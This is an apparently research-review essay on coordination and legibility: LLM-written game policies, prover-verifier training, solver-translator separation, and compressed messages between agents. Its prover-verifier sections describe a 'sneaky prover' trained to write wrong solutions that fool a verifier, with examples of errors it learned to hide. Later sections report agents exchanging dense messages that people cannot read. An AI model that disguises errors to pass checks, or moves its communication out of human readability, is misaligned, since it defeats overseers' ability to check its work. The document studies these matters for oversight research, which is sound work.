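A policy can be ordinary code instead of a neural network. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had language models write such policies. Each model received the rules of a game and had two hours to write a program, run it with a second copy of the program and improve it. The researchers told the model that its program would later play with programs from independent runs, and warned it against private conventions. The model could not see those programs, and it chose the final version by its own judgement. The finished program played without the model's help.

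The main test was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. Only one cook can see the order, and the team gains 20 points for a correct soup and loses 20 for a wrong one. In the "grounded" kitchens, pressing a button shows both cooks the order but loses the team 5 points. In the "demonstration" kitchens, the second cook can infer the order from the first ingredient its partner puts in the pot. In the "test-time" kitchens, the cooks have only arbitrary signals and must work out what the signals mean from the results of their deliveries.

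The table shows average scores with partners from other runs. The first column gives the best result from six methods for training networks.

| Kitchen | Best trained network | GPT-6 Astra's programs | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
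| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The programs also had the highest cross-play scores in all three versions of Yokai. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 points and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. In the version where players can forget cards, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 6.5 and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 6.9, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games.

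The test-time kitchens best show how a program can handle a partner whose conventions it doesn't know. In one of Claude Fable 5.1's programs, the cook's code explicitly uses Bayesian reasoning about its partner's policy. It assigns probabilities to 17 explanations of the partner's behaviour, including that the partner is giving no useful signal, and updates them based on how the signals change around deliveries. Some programs also change their own signals when the partner makes the wrong soup.

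Much of the programs' ability came from GPT-6 Astra's existing knowledge rather than from self-play feedback. Its programs beat the best trained networks in nine of ten environments even when it had to write them in one attempt, without running them. Refinement usually improved them. Two runs of the same model also share that knowledge, which may help their programs agree. But shared knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because programs by different models cooperated well too, and GPT-6 Astra could not name or describe any of the six kitchens when asked about the benchmark.

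Code can contain private conventions, just as a network can. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with their own copies but lost more with partners from other runs.

### Giving the programs human conventions

In Hanabi, the best set of programs averaged 21.93 points when playing with copies of themselves, compared with more than 24 for trained networks. Chirra and colleagues think it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long series of hints implies, while a recurrent network can learn to do this over billions of moves.

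In a second condition, the models could read the H-Group's description of its basic conventions, with worked examples. The last two rows of the table show hybrid networks trained with the help of these programs. All scores are for two players.

| Policy | Copy of itself | Another run | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
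| With written conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| With written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The written conventions raised scores with the Will-Hanabi bot by 5 to 8 points, almost to the bot's score when it plays with itself. They had no consistent effect on scores with the human proxies, even though the proxies had learned from people who use the H-Group's system. Those people may use more advanced conventions than the basic ones described.

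Even without the description, the programs scored much higher with the bot than the trained networks did, which averaged about 4 to 6 points. The models had probably already learned something about the conventions. When asked about them, the four models tested earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the rules, but solved only 42% to 75% of the worked examples. Weaker models could not turn the description into good code. When GPT-5.5 was given the conventions to follow, its programs' average score with copies of themselves fell from 16.76 points to 11.40.

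In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses when the model had the description and none when it did not. The Will-Hanabi bot completed 48%.

### Can people understand the programs?

An analyst can find some rules by reading the code. One of Claude Fable 5.1's Hanabi programs, written without the conventions, treats certain hints as a sign that a card is playable. If it plays such a card and loses a life, it gives those hints less extra weight, and after a second failure it gives them no extra weight. Finding the same rule in a network would take many probes and interventions.

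But Chirra and colleagues did not test whether people understand the programs, and they used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret them. Better coordination also tended to come with more complicated programs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the programs that cooperated best across runs, and their programs had the most possible paths through the code, about 135 and 160 on average, compared with about 50 for two of the weakest models. Across all the games, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 182 lines and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 316.

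These programs are probably too complicated to meet Lipton's strictest standard of transparency, simulatability, but they come closer to meeting his weaker standard, that each part has an intuitive explanation. The model's comments in the code help, but they describe what each rule is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does.

A prediction test like the one for human teammates would also help here. One group would read the code, another would only watch the program play, and both would predict its moves in new positions. If both groups did equally well, reading the code would have added little to what a teammate could learn by watching. The Diplomacy study is a reason to run such a test rather than rely on readers' opinions.

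### What the hybrid gains and gives up

The hybrid is a recurrent network that learns from self-play, with an additional penalty when it disagrees with a program:

L_hybrid = L_SP + λ · L_CE

L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss. L_CE is high when the network gives a low probability to the move the program would make in the same position. Chirra and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and used high-entropy training, so the network can depart from the program when another move earns enough extra reward.

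The hybrids scored about 2.5 points more than their programs in self-play, and 3 to 4 points more with the human proxies. They also kept the conventions. In two-player games they did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than the programs, and in three-player games the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 45% of available finesses. The advantage with the bot disappeared in larger games. With five players, the Astra hybrid averaged 20.03 points with the bot, compared with 20.91 for the programs.

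The network became more legible to these partners but harder for an analyst to understand. An analyst can read the program's rule for trusting a hint in its code, but the network learned only from the moves the program would make, and it may choose the same move for a different reason. The program also explains least about the moves that make the hybrid better, because the hybrid and the program disagree on those moves.

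The program can still help an analyst study the network. The analyst could run both on the same positions and focus probes and patching on those where they choose different moves, which would be a smaller task than explaining the whole network. Where the two agree, the analyst could change one card or hint at a time and check whether the network's move changes when it should under the program's rule.

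## Language models trained to be checked by another model

Unlike a Hanabi player, a language model can write out its reasons, but a reader who may be much less capable still has to judge whether they are sound. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model writes a solution to a problem, and a second model judges from the text whether the answer is correct. As with Ann and Ben, the writer has to learn what this particular reader can follow, and the reader has to learn how far to trust the writer, though here the reader interprets text instead of moves.

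*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the idea of training a model to be checked by another model, and early work used it for yes-or-no questions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to grade-school maths problems, where the model has to find a numerical answer as well as defend it.

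### Two provers and a verifier

The *verifier* is a small language model that scores how convincing a solution is. A much larger model plays two roles, and its prompt specifies which one to take. It earns reward for correct solutions with high scores as the *helpful prover*, and for wrong solutions with high scores as the *sneaky prover*.

The sneaky prover is there to stop the verifier from trusting any solution that merely looks tidy. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if two conditions hold:

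- **Completeness.** The helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Real networks can meet these conditions only approximately. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A new verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
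2. A new prover learns by reinforcement against this verifier, in a randomly assigned role for each problem.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training examples for the next round.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the examples carry over. Each new verifier trains on the examples that fooled the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to find a different trick.

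OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

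The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the prover's attempts at the same problem.

| Solution | Score compared with average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 above | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 above | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct or wrong | Any amount below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover can therefore lose more for a correct solution that is slightly unconvincing than for a wrong one that is slightly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two provers then developed different writing styles. The researchers suspect that this difference lets a verifier judge solutions by style without learning to check the maths. With the reward in the table, even a network trained to tell the two provers apart could hardly distinguish them by the last round.

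### What the training cost in accuracy

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several ways within one solution. Later, its text became largely unintelligible, even though it still reached correct answers.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 80% accuracy for the prover trained only for correctness and 60% for the one trained to be checkable. This 20-point difference is the *legibility tax*, the accuracy a model loses when researchers train it to produce output that another model can check. According to OpenAI, the checkable prover achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone, so the starting model's accuracy would have been about 40%.

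### Could people check the solutions too?

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether text that a small model could check was also easier for people to check. People judged solutions only after training, when 75 contractors had up to 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator, scratch paper or feedback on whether their judgements were right. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model, from two stages of correctness-only training, and from the helpful provers. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

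OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging the highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they were about as good at judging its solutions as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved considerably more problems.

This is good evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people. The training preserved legibility but did not raise it, since the starting model had already learned from human-written derivations. All the methods included the same small penalty for moving away from that model, so the penalty alone can't explain why the helpful prover stayed legible.

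The choice of problems may have exaggerated some differences. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems whose 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, which were about a third of the problems in each round. If they did this separately for each prover, the most accurate provers would have lost more of their easy problems, so people would have judged them on harder ones.

The main study also provides little evidence about deliberate deception, because its wrong solutions were the provers' ordinary mistakes. An earlier pilot did include the sneaky prover. Ten people had a minute to judge each solution, and they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline. GPT-4's ratings of separate parts of the solutions offer some independent support for the pilot's result. The worst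 part of a sneaky solution remained clearly flawed, while the average part became more sound.

The verifier's size also affected training. Results were similar when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with 1/10,000 of that compute led to weak provers with poor legibility, and one as large as the prover led to provers that were strong but also poorly legible. A small model is therefore a useful substitute for a human reader only within a certain range of sizes, which researchers would have to find again for other models and tasks.

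Most adults could also solve these problems themselves, given time. The time limit simulates being unable to check everything, but it doesn't test whether readers can check solutions to problems they couldn't solve themselves.

### Why clarity competed with accuracy

In the maze, a clearer leader could raise the team's score because the follower acted on what it learned. The verifier only judges the finished solution to the maths problem, so a clearer solution gets a better judgement but is no more likely to have the right answer.

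The prover also uses the text both to work out the answer and to explain it, and the steps that best help it solve the problem may not be the easiest for a reader to follow. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they may therefore have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. They suggest letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn its work into a readable solution.

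The training method may have added to the loss of accuracy. The helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover, which was learning to give wrong answers. The reward also penalised correct solutions with below-average scores.

### Separating the solver from the translator

In February 2026, Kim and Lee tested this separation. They trained a *solver* only for correct answers, froze it, and then trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it saw the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

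| System | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Older prover-verifier method | 22.3% |

The test had 1,024 problems, so the solver and the decoupled system differed by one correct answer. The design nearly guarantees such a close match, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator followed that instruction 99.8% of the time.

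The 22.3% comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, which used different models and stopped after four rounds. Their version kept only 27% of the improvement from correctness-only training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment, so it probably overstates the usual tax. Kim and Lee also suggest that a single prover might have done better if it could reason privately before writing its explanation, in which case avoiding the tax might not require a second model.

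### What a faithful translation has to preserve

Because solving and translating are separate jobs, Kim and Lee require the translator to be *faithful*, which means it keeps the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. If the translator could change the answer, it would have to solve the problem again, and the reader would no longer be checking the solver's work. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a good translation should make those mistakes easy to find.

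The training reward doesn't clearly encourage this. The program compares four translations of each solution. If the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses its standardised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 with four translations, and one that scores below average loses 2. The translator therefore loses least when its text is only just more convincing than average, and it is never rewarded for making a wrong solution look clearly wrong.

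Faithfulness also covers only the final answer. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation calculates the 42 and the 126, leaves out the addition, and gives 168. The sneaky translation shows the same two steps but gives 126. Someone who read only the steps would have more reason to accept the wrong answer, because it matches the result of the last step.

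Kim and Lee's experiment shows that a system can keep its accuracy while rewriting its solutions. They ran no human evaluation, so the experiment does not show whether people can judge the result. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but the library example shows that such text can be harder to check.

Even a complete translation may not describe how the solver found its answer, so it can be legible without making the solver transparent.

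### Can separately trained models read each other's reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ran a text-based test resembling inter-seed cross-play. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on grade-school maths, either by rewarding correct answers or by having the models imitate worked solutions, with five random seeds for each method. Each model then read part of a solution from another run, without seeing the question, and guessed the other model's final answer.

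With Llama and Gemma, the models trained for correct answers understood one another less well than the imitators did, but with Qwen they understood one another better. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to find new ways of working. This fits the results, but three models are too few to establish it. The imitators had also all copied the same worked solutions, which is an obvious reason for their writing to be similar.

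Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting a model's drift from human language limits the reward it can reach. An accurate model can still be readable under this result, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning and counts human mistakes as part of human language. By that measure, a model that wrote plain English and never gave a wrong answer would have drifted infinitely far.

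In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 stronger models. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to be less legible, meaning that it helped the small models less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39) and there were clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, was among the four most accurate models, and its reasoning helped the most.

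### Messages between cooperating models

Shortening the messages that language-model agents exchange saves computing time. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress text without keeping it readable for people. The models produced dense mixtures of languages, symbols and emojis. Two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that communicated this way used 39% fewer tokens and kept 96.6% of their usual score. Gemini paired with GPT-5.4 used 44% fewer and kept 99.7%.

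In a separate test, university students answered questions about ten texts less accurately when the texts were compressed, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. Zhu and colleagues did not ask people to read the agents' own messages. Other models could often read the compressed texts, and five of them kept at least 95% of their usual accuracy on texts that GPT-5.4 had compressed. These models had learned from overlapping text and needed no shared practice, whereas Hanabi agents usually can't interpret a code that agents from another run developed through self-play.

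*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same messages. GPT-4o described one of ten invented flags, and the receiver had to pick it out. With ordinary descriptions of up to five words, 15 people were right 85% of the time and another copy of GPT-4o 97%. With single words from a concise language the sender had made up, people were right 43% of the time and GPT-4o 71%, although neither had seen the sender's word list. Some of the drop must come from the shorter messages, but people weren't tested on ordinary one-word descriptions, so the effect of length on them can't be separated from the effect of the made-up words.

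In both studies, the models wrote this way because their prompts told them to. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model to be brief. The model described pictures to another model, and training favoured the shortest description that this listener understood. The trained model then played a game with people in which it repeatedly described the same four pictures. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter during a game while people's success rose by about 15%. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people responded 52% faster. Training for success alone made the messages longer, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand.

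Messages optimised for a model listener during training can still be readable to people. But the people in these games saw the correct picture after every guess, so they could learn the model's short names as they played. Vaduguru and colleagues did not test outsiders who read only the last few messages.
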